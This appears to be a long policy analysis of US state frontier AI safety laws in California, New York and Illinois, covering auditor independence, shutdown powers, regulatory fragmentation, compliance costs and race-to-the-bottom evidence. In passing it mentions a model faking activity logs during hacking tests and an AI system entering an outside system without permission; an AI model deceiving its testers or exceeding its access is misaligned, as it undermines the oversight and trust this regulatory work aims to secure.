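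An Illinois auditor can therefore do much of the reading that would overwhelm a small state office. But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the law largely holds developers to frameworks they wrote themselves, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak one. The state can check an auditor's work with little effort by choosing a few findings from each report and asking for the evidence behind them, but it still needs someone who can understand that evidence.

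The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may not get next year's contract.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging a safety framework is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor hired by an AI company has the same incentive to report what the client wants.

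California passed two laws in September 2026 that deal with part of the problem. The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for choosing them by January 2028, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A verifier can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the company has any control over the verifier's conclusions, and must have procedures for suspending verifiers.

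No developer has to hire a verifier. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An early draft of the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against injury lawsuits, and a later draft would have created a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire one at all.

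The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells an audit of the internal controls that California law requires for AI must be on the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't review its own work or assign anyone to the audit who, as the company's employee, was materially involved in the audited matter during the previous year. Its report must identify any gaps in the evidence or access it received, which should make it easier to spot restrictions like OpenAI's limit on the dates METR could study. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

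Legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company right after finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

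In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations objected that the AI auditing field is "virtually non-existent" and lacks standard procedures, professional rules and resources. They are probably right that a sudden demand for audits would attract some poor auditors. The register makes auditors easier to identify and discipline, but joining it doesn't prove competence. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

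Running a register also costs money. The Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is at least twice what the governor proposed for the Department of Justice's SB 53 staff. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a global accounting firm could afford more easily than a small research group. The final law differs from that version, so it may cost less.

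None of these rules stops a developer from choosing its own auditor. It would be better for a state, or several states together, to assign auditors and pay them from a mandatory fee on developers. Anthropic has proposed something similar, with government or pooled funding for evaluators. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have CAISI license verifiers and receive their results, but developers would still hire the verifiers.

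Illinois should settle this soon, because its first audits may start before California has recognised any verifiers, although Governor Newsom has told state agencies to speed up work on both California laws.

### Shutdown orders and California's other proposals

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom of California published recommendations that would take the state well beyond requiring transparency. They came from the Government Operations Agency, with advice from four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the September order that led to them revives parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

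The first recommendation is for the state, instead of each company, to set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. To write a useful standard, officials would need access to unreleased models, tests that predict real danger, and a way to update those tests as models change. They could start quickly by copying the best current company framework, but that might commit everyone to that company's mistakes.

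The second is a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare containment plans in advance and have someone verify them. Using this power would be harder than creating it in law, because officials would need someone on duty who can assess the evidence at night, a list of who can stop each system, and a way to confirm that it has stopped. They should also know which hospitals or utilities rely on the model. A judge should review the order within days, because a wrong one could do serious damage.

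Even a fairly accurate test would produce many wrong orders if real emergencies are rare. Suppose the state receives 100 alarms a year, two of which are real. Its test catches both, but wrongly confirms 5% of the other 98, or about five. Only two of its seven shutdown orders would be justified. Officials could reduce the harm by starting with smaller steps, such as ordering the developer to cut an experimental model's internet access while leaving its public products running.

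The third would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Ziosi and colleagues also say California will need to respond to this possibility and strengthen its supply of independent evaluators.

A cap would be the hardest of the three powers to use. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so the state would have to decide how much human direction is enough. It could measure the computing power a developer gives to AI-run experiments, or the share of design decisions a person reviews. The state would have to get both figures from the company, and the second is easy to fake, since an engineer can approve a hundred changes without reading any.

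The state would therefore need inspectors or a trusted auditor with continuing access to internal records. California might eventually build a team of inspectors. A small state almost certainly could not, and it would gain little from passing a law that grants the same power, except perhaps a legal basis for acting on California's findings.

### What workplace safety can tell us

It is too early to compare how well states enforce AI laws, but states have enforced workplace safety rules unequally for decades. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state that wants its own inspectorate must show the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that it will be "at least as effective" as the federal program and will have the legal powers, qualified staff and money to do the work. When OSHA issues a new standard, the state normally has six months to adopt an equivalent.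 OSHA monitors the results and publishes regular evaluations.

Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run workplace safety plans that cover private employers. In the other states, federal inspectors cover them. *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* (2009), by the legal scholar Alison Morantz, compares the two systems in construction, where the work is dangerous and the hazards are similar across the country. It uses statistical controls to account for other differences.

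State inspectors were more lenient than federal inspectors, typically citing fewer violations and collecting lower fines for each one. The effect on safety was less clear. Federal enforcement was associated with significantly fewer deaths, but not with lower rates of nonfatal injury, which were if anything higher.

The result may be mixed because employers record nonfatal injuries themselves, and those who expect a strict inspector may record them more honestly. Deaths are much harder to hide. State inspectors might also be good at persuading firms to fix everyday hazards but worse at deterring the most serious risks. Morantz's comparison can't fully separate these explanations, and states that chose to run their own plans may differ from the others in ways that affect safety. Deaths are also rare enough for a few bad accidents to change the figures.

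Federal reviews show more clearly how enforcement can fail. After a series of construction deaths in Las Vegas, OSHA examined Nevada's programme in 2009 and found that the state had avoided citing employers for "willful" violations, the most serious kind, even where the evidence supported it. Inspectors had lacked support from managers and lawyers. A state AI office could have the same problem if its engineers find a breach but nobody is willing to take a large developer to court.

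*OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are At Least As Effective*, a 2011 report by the Labor Department's inspector general, found that four decades after the law passed, OSHA still mostly measured what states did, such as how many inspections they carried out, instead of whether workers were safer. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), GAO found that many state programmes struggled to hire and keep inspectors, partly because private employers paid more. States would find it even harder to keep AI specialists.

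The comparison with construction is fairly close for companies that use AI. A state has thousands of employers, landlords and clinics, and lenient enforcement mostly puts its own residents at risk. If a state rarely checks hiring software used by its employers, a stricter neighbouring state won't check it instead.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one state's successful case against one of them can protect people everywhere. The ability of the best state enforcer therefore matters more than the average, and fifty moderately good offices could be worth less than one that can win a difficult case. But depending on one office is risky, because it could lose its budget or become unwilling to bring difficult cases.

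Evidence is also harder to get. A building inspector can see a missing guardrail from the street, but an AI investigator may not know that a test log exists until the company produces it. An "at least as effective" rule for AI would need to cover a state's access to records and its staff's ability to interpret them, as well as the wording of its statute and the size of its fines.

A federal reviewer could compare states by giving several of them the same file from a closed case, with the outcome removed, and seeing which ones find the breach. Counting AI disasters would not work, because there will hopefully be too few to compare.

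## Keeping different states' rules compatible

If several states read the same closed file and disagree about whether the company broke the law, the cause may be a gap in skill or a difference in their laws. President Trump's December 2025 order treats differences between state AI laws as a burden in themselves. The size of that burden depends on what the differences require a company to do.

### What counts as fragmentation

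People call state rules a "patchwork" in three situations. In one, states have different rules because they have different needs. For example, California's prisons use software to predict which prisoners will be arrested again, so California has a reason to regulate that software, while a state that doesn't use it has no such reason.

Large frontier developers will have to renew their registration every two years in New York but every year in Illinois, though nothing about Illinois seems to call for the extra paperwork.

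Agencies sometimes apply identical rules differently because some have more technical skill. An office with engineers might decide that the faked activity logs in OpenAI's tests were close enough to reportable deception to investigate, while one without engineers might accept a letter from the company's lawyers.

Only pointless variation in states' rules and uneven skill in enforcing them count as fragmentation, since both raise costs or leave gaps without serving a local need. A single national set of rules would end the pointless variation, but the uneven skill would remain if states still did the enforcing.

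Counts of state AI laws don't separate these situations. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills signed by governors in 2025, about 21% of those active. CCIA, a technology trade association, puts the year's total at 131. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 enacted bills, including bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and budgets that fund AI research without requiring any company to change its product.

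### The three frontier laws, clause by clause

The table compares California's enacted *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) with New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The last column shows what a large developer that already complies in California would have to add.

| Clause | California | New York | Illinois | Extra work |
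|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, but exempts university research | Same | None |
| Reportable incident | Four triggers | Same | Same | None |
| Safety framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten, from January 2028 | Perhaps a longer document |
| Report on each new model | Seven basic facts, plus risk summaries from large developers | Same | Summaries must be machine-readable | A new file format |
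| Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State must agree to another schedule | State must agree to updates | A letter |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, to two offices | Faster reporting |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee | Forms and fees |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Hiring an auditor |
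| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | Almost none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reports | For incident reports | For the whole law, if they require audits | None yet |

Two of the eleven clauses would substantially change what the developer must do, by requiring it to report sooner and to hire an auditor. Three change a form, a file format or a fee. One, New York's phrase "in detail", might require a longer safety framework, though the developer could publish the longer version everywhere. The other five add little or nothing.

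None of the three laws forbids what another requires, so a developer can obey them all by following the strictest rule on each point. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to do that wherever they operate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as largely harmonised.

The difference in deadlines is fragmentation, because Californians don't need to hear about a danger later than people in Illinois do. It is also easy for developers to handle. Under the amended New York law, the 72 hours run from either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a careful developer can send the same report to all three states on the Illinois timetable.

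Illinois's audit is harder to classify. Its residents use the same models as everyone else, so no local need explains it. But it provides the regular compliance check that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing in California. It is better to treat the audit as reflecting a disagreement about how much checking is enough, and to judge it by its results.

The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. It does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. The enacted text lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the audit reports they send to the state, although a California legislative analysis of SB 315 gave the impression that Illinois officials would see the full reports.

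### Gaps that cost developers nothing

Some differences between state laws matter even though they give companies no extra work. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, and it is unclear whether California's protections would cover a safety engineer working in New York. If they don't, that engineer could have less protection when reporting a skipped test than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

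The states also differ in whom they may tell about an incident. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which presumably includes other states. Illinois's and California's lists of recipients don't include other states. California might therefore be unable to share incident reports with New York, even though New York could share its own with California.

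The definitions match now but may diverge. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026. Legislators will face pressure to change the threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by January 2027. New York's first report with recommendations is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California alone raised its training-compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations, some models below that level could need a safety framework in New York and Illinois but not in California. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

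### What compliance costs

Official estimates cover the cost of complying with related rules, but not with all three frontier laws. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) reviewed two of these estimates for AEI.

California commissioned economists to work out the cost of new privacy rules, which require risk assessments and let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a risk assessment would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. Complying with the rules on automated decisions would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours and cost about $22,000 to $33,000.

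A proposed federal rule from the Biden years is closer to the frontier laws because it would have required quarterly reports from companies with the most advanced models. The Commerce Department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade associations said this was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested it would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even her lower figure would be more than $1,700 an hour for 333 hours, so she must have expected much more work than the government did.

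Neither side can easily prove its case. Rinehart cites a GAO review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He then asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours for the Commerce rule and got 280, 380 and 1,140. He treats these as a rough check on the official number. That seems generous, because the highest is four times the lowest and none has been compared with the hours companies actually worked.

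AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic* applies the same method to what appears to be an early version of the RAISE Act and estimates 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. At about $101 an hour, the lawyer's wage in California's estimate, that work would cost $108,000 to $283,000. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, even the top figure is less than 0.06% of revenue. A company that already complies in California would have done most of this work before New York's law took effect.

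The figures in the political debate are far larger because they measure other things. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute (2025) projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its law on high-risk AI systems, which it replaced in May 2026. That law covered ordinary businesses that use AI, so the projection is of little use for estimating the effects of rules for a few frontier developers.

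CCIA claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from economic growth that CCIA assumes would follow, and the other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. None of it is an estimate of what companies spend on compliance.

The most useful number for the argument about uniformity would be the extra cost of complying with a second and third state law after a company has complied with the first. The Illinois audit will probably account for most of that cost, but nobody will know its price until companies start hiring auditors.

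### One rule or several

The argument for uniformity doesn't depend on the large figures. The Fortune commentary *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that big technology companies can afford lawyers for every state but startups can't. This is a serious objection to fifty different laws on hiring software, which a ten-person company might sell nationwide. It applies much less to the frontier laws, because a startup below the computing threshold has no duties under them. A startup above the threshold but below $500 million in revenue doesn't need a safety framework, an audit or a registration.

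*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm a16z, argues more broadly that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. It claims that bills like California's and New York's impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the local benefits. But a fair comparison would also include the benefits to people outside the state.

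The White House makes a similar case for a single, light national standard. California and Illinois apply part of this reasoning to their own local governments. Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state, and California overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. Cities are probably even less able than small states to hire model evaluators.

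When several states oversee the same developer, one regulator may catch what another misses. Suppose each state's office has a 30% chance of noticing that a developer's risk summary is misleading. If three offices work independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one notices. If all three read the same summary and ask the same questions, the chance stays close to 30%. Overlap is therefore most valuable when the offices look at different evidence, as they would if Illinois had an audit, California had a whistleblower and New York had technical records.

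Overlap also causes problems during an incident, when officials from three states may call the same engineer while she is trying to shut down an agent. The states could agree that one of them makes the first call and shares the answers, and still investigate separately afterwards.

Oxford Economics' *The consequences of divergent state antitrust laws and enforcement* (2026), prepared for a software industry association, describes much the same trade-off. It stresses the uncertainty and legal complexity that separate enforcement creates, but acknowledges that state experiments may have some benefits.

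### Copying another state's text

New York shows how quickly a state can remove differences by copying another state's rules. Its original law defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions of their own. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

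Illinois then copied the same definitions. Governor JB Pritzker presented the law as part of a push for a state-led national framework, according to the Daily Herald.

A state that copies a law also copies its mistakes. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside all three. If California now widens its definition, New York and Illinois will have to amend theirs or be left with the narrower one. States that share a text should agree on a date to review it together.

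### Accepting compliance with another law

A state can instead treat a company as compliant if the company obeys another law that is at least as strict. Lawyers call this deemed compliance. All three frontier laws allow it, but only for federal rules, not for other states' laws.

California and New York would accept a federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois would also require the federal rule to match its requirements for risk assessments and audits. No federal rule currently qualifies. If one did, a developer that chose to follow it and then broke it would also violate state law, so the state could still seek a penalty.

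These clauses would have different effects if Congress acted. New York requires a developer using the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it reports to the federal government, but California and Illinois don't. Those two states could therefore stop receiving reports as soon as they accepted a federal system, including reports their emergency staff might need. They can fix this by adding New York's requirement to their own laws.

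States could also accept one another's filings. California could treat a report sent to New York within 72 hours as meeting its own 15-day deadline, provided the developer sent California a copy. California should cite a dated version of New York's law, as with a borrowed technical standard.

### Shared forms

Illinois's reporting form must cover the same four items as California's and New York's, so one form could serve all three states. New York and Illinois also ask for nearly the same registration details, including three contacts and, for private companies, anyone who owns 5% or more.

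State financial regulators already share a national licensing system for mortgage lenders. Since 2008, a lender has been able to enter its details once and apply to several states through the system. Each state still makes its own decision and charges its own fee. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the state's AI office, uses the system and so has experience with this kind of arrangement.

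A common form could also include questions that the statutes leave out, such as whether the model is still running. States might have to make answering them voluntary at first.

### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

State insurance regulators write model texts together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin says that existing law, including bans on unfair discrimination, already applies to decisions insurers make with AI. It also says each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems and checking those it buys, and lists the records a regulator may ask to see.

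By 2025 about two dozen jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, had adopted the model bulletin. Adoption was quick partly because a bulletin explains existing law, so a commissioner can issue one without a legislative vote. Most changes states made were small, such as replacing the model's legal references with their own. Connecticut went further and required insurers based there to certify their compliance every year.

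California, Colorado, New York and Texas used their own rules or guidance. Colorado, for example, has a binding regulation on how insurers use outside data and algorithms. Big insurers therefore still face differences in several of their largest markets, although a company with a good written programme can probably use most of it everywhere.

Regulators who adopt the same text may still examine insurers differently, so the commissioners also developed a common set of questions for examiners, which twelve states signed up to pilot in 2026. Frontier AI regulators could likewise adopt a shared text and common questions, but they have no equivalent association with its own staff and budget to draft them.

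### Germany's data protection conference

Germany offers a test of how unevenly authorities apply rules that are almost identical. Its 18 data protection authorities, one federal, two in Bavaria and one in each other state, enforce the same European regulation. They coordinate through a joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, whose chair rotates each year.

The conference works well when the authorities broadly agree. It publishes joint guidance, including a 2024 guide for organisations choosing and using AI systems. A company that follows the guide has a good idea of what most of the authorities expect, and a small authority gets advice it might not have been able to write alone.

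Its weakness is that members don't have to follow its positions. In 2020 the conference voted nine to eight to endorse a critical assessment of Microsoft's office software, and the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Hesse and Saarland publicly objected that the assessment wasn't ready for a decision. In 2022 the conference concluded that customers still couldn't show they were using the product lawfully. In 2025, after talks with Microsoft, Hesse's commissioner said that organisations there could do so. A school in Hesse could therefore get a more encouraging answer about the software than a school in another state.

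Hesse may have been right, since the product and its contract terms had changed, but the conference has no way to settle such a dispute for everyone. German law does provide one for votes on the European data protection board, where the authorities must present a single position and can decide it by majority.

American states could start with a joint panel of engineers and lawyers that publishes non-binding opinions on hard questions, such as whether faking logs during a hacking test is a reportable incident. A state could disagree with an opinion but would have to publish its reasons. The panel would help small states most, because they could follow its opinions without hiring a panel of their own.

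### Checking a new bill

A reader can test a new state bill for fragmentation by putting it beside the closest existing law and asking five questions:

1. Which clauses differ in substance or wording?
2. What local need, or known gap in the existing law, explains each difference?
3. What would a company's staff do differently because of it?
4. Could the company satisfy both laws at once, preferably with the same document?
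5. Would the office in charge reach the same answer as other states' offices if it read the same file?

Suppose a fourth state copies California's law with four changes. The state requires a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, designs its own incident form, demands an annual audit, and gives the work to an office with no engineers.

The wider reporting duty passes the second question because it would catch cases like Hugging Face, and other states should consider copying it. The new form fails it, so legislators should replace it with the common one. The audit may be useful, but a developer shouldn't have to pay two auditors to read the same logs. The bill should accept an Illinois audit report and require only what that report leaves out. The same overlap could soon arise in Michigan, where CSIS reports that a pending bill would also require outside evaluation.

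The most serious problem is that the office has no engineers, and no one would discover that by comparing the two texts. Before the bill passes, its sponsors should be able to name the people who will read the first report, whether they work for the state or for a neighbouring state that has agreed to help.

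## Testing for a race to weaken the rules

A state that has an office with no engineers enforce a strict AI law may have planned badly, or it may want companies to know they won't be closely checked. The second possibility worries people who expect a race to the bottom, in which states competing for investment weaken their rules one after another until everyone has less protection than they want.

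Four things have to be true for that to happen:

1. The activity can move from one state to another.
2. Moving gets the company out of the rule.
3. States value the investment more than the protection they give up for it.
4. Each state responds to what the others do.

If one of these is false, states may still end up with weak rules, but for another reason that probably needs a different remedy.

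### A game with two states

Suppose two states compete for investment worth 10. They split it equally if their rules are both strict or both lax, but if only one state has lax rules, it gets all the investment. Each lax state causes 6 of harm. The table shows what one state ends up with, depending on who bears that harm.

| Who bears the harm | Both strict | Only this state lax | Only the other state lax | Both lax |
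|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lax state bears all 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| The lax state bears 2, its neighbour 4 | 5 | 8 | −4 | −1 |

In the first row, a state with a strict neighbour gets 5 by staying strict and 4 by going lax. If the neighbour is lax, the state gets 0 by staying strict and −1 by going lax. Staying strict is better either way, so no race starts. In the second row, a state with a strict neighbour gets 5 by staying strict and 8 by going lax. If the neighbour is lax, it gets −4 by staying strict and −1 by going lax. Both states therefore go lax and get −1 each, when they could have had 5 each by staying strict.

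Going lax always brings a state an extra 5 of investment, so a state gains by going lax whenever its own share of the harm is below 5. This can happen even without spillover. If laxity did only 4 of harm, all of it at home, both states would still go lax, and each would end up with 1 instead of 5. A governor whose state bears all 6 of the harm but who counts only half of it would also go lax.

### Revesz's objection and Engel's reply

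The legal scholar Richard Revesz began attacking the race argument in 1992, when it was the standard case for federal environmental law. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), he treats competing states as sellers of the right to locate within their borders. Competition among sellers is usually good for everyone, so he asks why it should be bad when the sellers are states.

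He relies on a model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which many jurisdictions compete for mobile capital. Each one sets a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital raises residents' wages, but attracting it means giving up tax revenue or clean air. Under perfect competition, each jurisdiction sets a tax that just covers the services it provides to companies, such as police and fire protection. It tightens its environmental standard until the most residents would pay for slightly cleaner air equals the wages they would lose by getting it. Oates and Schwab show that these choices are best for society.

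The game above has a different outcome because a state that wins the investment gains a windfall. In the model, competition has already removed such windfalls, so a state has no reason to accept more pollution than the extra wages are worth.

Revesz accepts that real competition between states is often imperfect, but he points out that the resulting rules can be too lax when a company has enough bargaining power and too strict when a state does. A federal floor helps only with rules that are too lax, and a ceiling is needed for those that are too strict. In AI, a state bidding for one enormous data centre has a weak bargaining position, while California may have a strong one because of its concentration of AI engineers.

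His last objection is that federal rules might only shift the race to other policies. If Congress took over environmental standards, states could compete by weakening other rules or by cutting taxes until they had too little money for public services.

Kirsten Engel, one of the critics Revesz was answering, had surveyed people who set or influenced state environmental standards. Nearly a third of the regulators said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict, and somewhat fewer said it had responded to a stricter standard elsewhere. A substantial minority of states had relaxed standards to attract industry, yet most research on where companies locate found that environmental rules had little effect. Engel concluded that states were giving up clean air for almost no benefit.

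Revesz replied that a small effect on location is still an effect, and that the original standards might have been too strict. Engel's survey could not rule that out. But her evidence also suggests that a race can happen even if companies don't move, as long as officials believe they will. An official with no technical staff may find it hard to judge whether an AI company's threat to move is serious.

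### What studies of state behaviour found

If states are racing to weaken their rules, a state that enforces more strictly than its rivals should relax to match them, while a laxer state should feel no pressure to tighten. If states follow one another in both directions, they are more likely to be copying each other or reacting to the same events.

In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) tested for such a race in how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste law each year from 1985 to 2000. States adjusted their enforcement in response to the states they competed with for investment, but they tightened it as well as loosened it, even when tightening would have put them at a disadvantage.

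Perhaps only vulnerable states weaken their rules to compete, and an average across all states hides the effect. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, tested this possibility by dividing states according to the size and growth of their economies, how easily their industries could move, and how much those industries polluted. Only size seemed to matter, with modest evidence that states with smaller economies were somewhat more likely to respond to their competitors. In several tests, the only states that responded were those that should be least vulnerable according to the theory.

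Other researchers disagreed about whether states respond to laxer or stricter competitors. Konisky describes work by Neal Woods on mining enforcement, which found that states relaxed enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors but did not tighten it when they were laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on pollution control and found nearly the reverse, with states following stricter competitors within two years for neighbours and five for more distant states.

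Konisky and Woods then studied a longer record together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which covers 35 years of surface mining and air pollution enforcement. They found the lopsided pattern that the race theory predicts, and in mining it was stronger under Republican presidents. This is the best evidence that states race, and it is more convincing because Konisky had earlier found otherwise. But it covers two kinds of heavy industry in which a company's choice of site largely determines which state's inspectors it deals with.

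The evidence from state laws is also mixed. Matthew Potoski surveyed state clean air programmes for a 2001 article and found that a substantial number of states went beyond federal standards, apparently because their citizens wanted them to. But many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) compared when states adopted these laws and how broad the laws were, and found that economic competition between states drove the laws' spread.

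These findings are compatible, since some states can exceed a federal floor while others promise never to. A similar promise would weaken oversight much more in AI, where there is no federal floor. A state that agreed to be no stricter than federal law on frontier models would have almost no rules for them.

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour rules, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They examined whether companies move in response to differences in regulation and whether governments set rules to influence those moves. Both conditions held only in rare circumstances. Usually, political pressure inside each place produced different rules, and where rules converged, it was mostly because governments had copied each other or agreed to match. The newer mining and air results are a reason to doubt that races are so rare, but they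 come from only one of the four fields.

### When a large market pulls standards up

Competition can also make rules stricter. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large market with strict emission standards has to meet them, and may find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. It then has less reason to oppose the same standards elsewhere and some reason to want its competitors held to them. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose car emission standards other states went on to adopt.

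Something similar can happen between countries. In *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, Saikawa asks whether countries race to tighten car emission standards. She cites Prakash and Potoski's argument that countries adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, when their main export markets have adopted it.

Chatbot laws are the clearest case in AI so far. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed similar laws, most of which built on the first two (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Republican-backed bills tended to be stricter about checking users' ages.

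Similarity among state AI laws may owe more to imitation than to market pressure. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article, gives several reasons why states copy mainstream laws. Companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a familiar law is less likely to provoke federal intervention. Copying a law is also easier than writing one for a state with few experts. But it can leave every state with the same modest law, including states that would have preferred a stronger one.

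### Which AI rules a company can escape

Revesz separates rules about products from rules about how companies make them. A state's product rules cover anything sold in the state, even if it was made elsewhere, while its rules about factories cover only those located there. Many AI safety laws work more like product rules. If a California law covers models offered to the state's residents, a developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin still has to obey it when offering models to Californians.

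The way companies respond to such laws suggests that they can't avoid them by relocating. xAI sued over Minnesota's nudification ban, which carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. It would have had little need to sue if it could escape the ban by moving an office. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed.

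A company can still avoid a state's rule by withdrawing its product, and small states are more exposed to that threat. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in the United States, spread evenly across the population. It would earn about $10 million in a state of 0.7 million people and about $570 million in California. A rule that existed in only one state and cost $20 million a year to follow might drive the developer out of the small state, but staying in California would still be profitable. A small state is therefore less likely to lose the product if it copies a rule that California already has, because following the rule in a second state costs the developer almost nothing extra.

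Some duties depend on where a developer operates. Whistleblower protection may cover only people who work in the state, so a developer might avoid it by moving its safety team. This matters for Connecticut, which in 2026 adopted the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model but not the duties to assess risks or report incidents.

Data centres fit the race argument better than anything else in AI. A developer can choose among many states before it builds, and a data centre brings the chosen state construction work and tax revenue. Brennen describes about 15 years in which state laws on data centres did little except offer tax breaks. States were competing by offering money rather than by weakening safety rules.

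That competition now seems to be easing. By 1 July 2026 states had passed 28 data centre laws, one more than a year earlier, and many gave states more control over where and how companies build. Oklahoma requires electric companies to charge very large customers for the costs of serving them. Idaho limited where data centres can get water for cooling. Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

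One possible reason, based on the game, is that higher electricity bills and water shortages fall largely on a state's own residents, who notice them, so the state bears more of the harm than it would from a dangerous model used nationwide. A finished data centre is also expensive to abandon, which gives the state more bargaining power after construction than before.

Building a data centre in Oklahoma doesn't exempt a developer's model from New York's safety law. But a developer can use the investment as leverage by hinting that it will build in another state if the governor signs a safety bill. The threat can work even though building elsewhere wouldn't exempt the model from the bill.

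It is harder to tell how much states value investment over protection. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that governors had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader AI bills because they considered the bills too onerous for the industry's development. State AI committees' reports also focus more on benefits than on risks. But Migineishvili and colleagues cite research by Parinandi and colleagues showing that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, so an enthusiastic report is a poor predictor of what a legislature will do.

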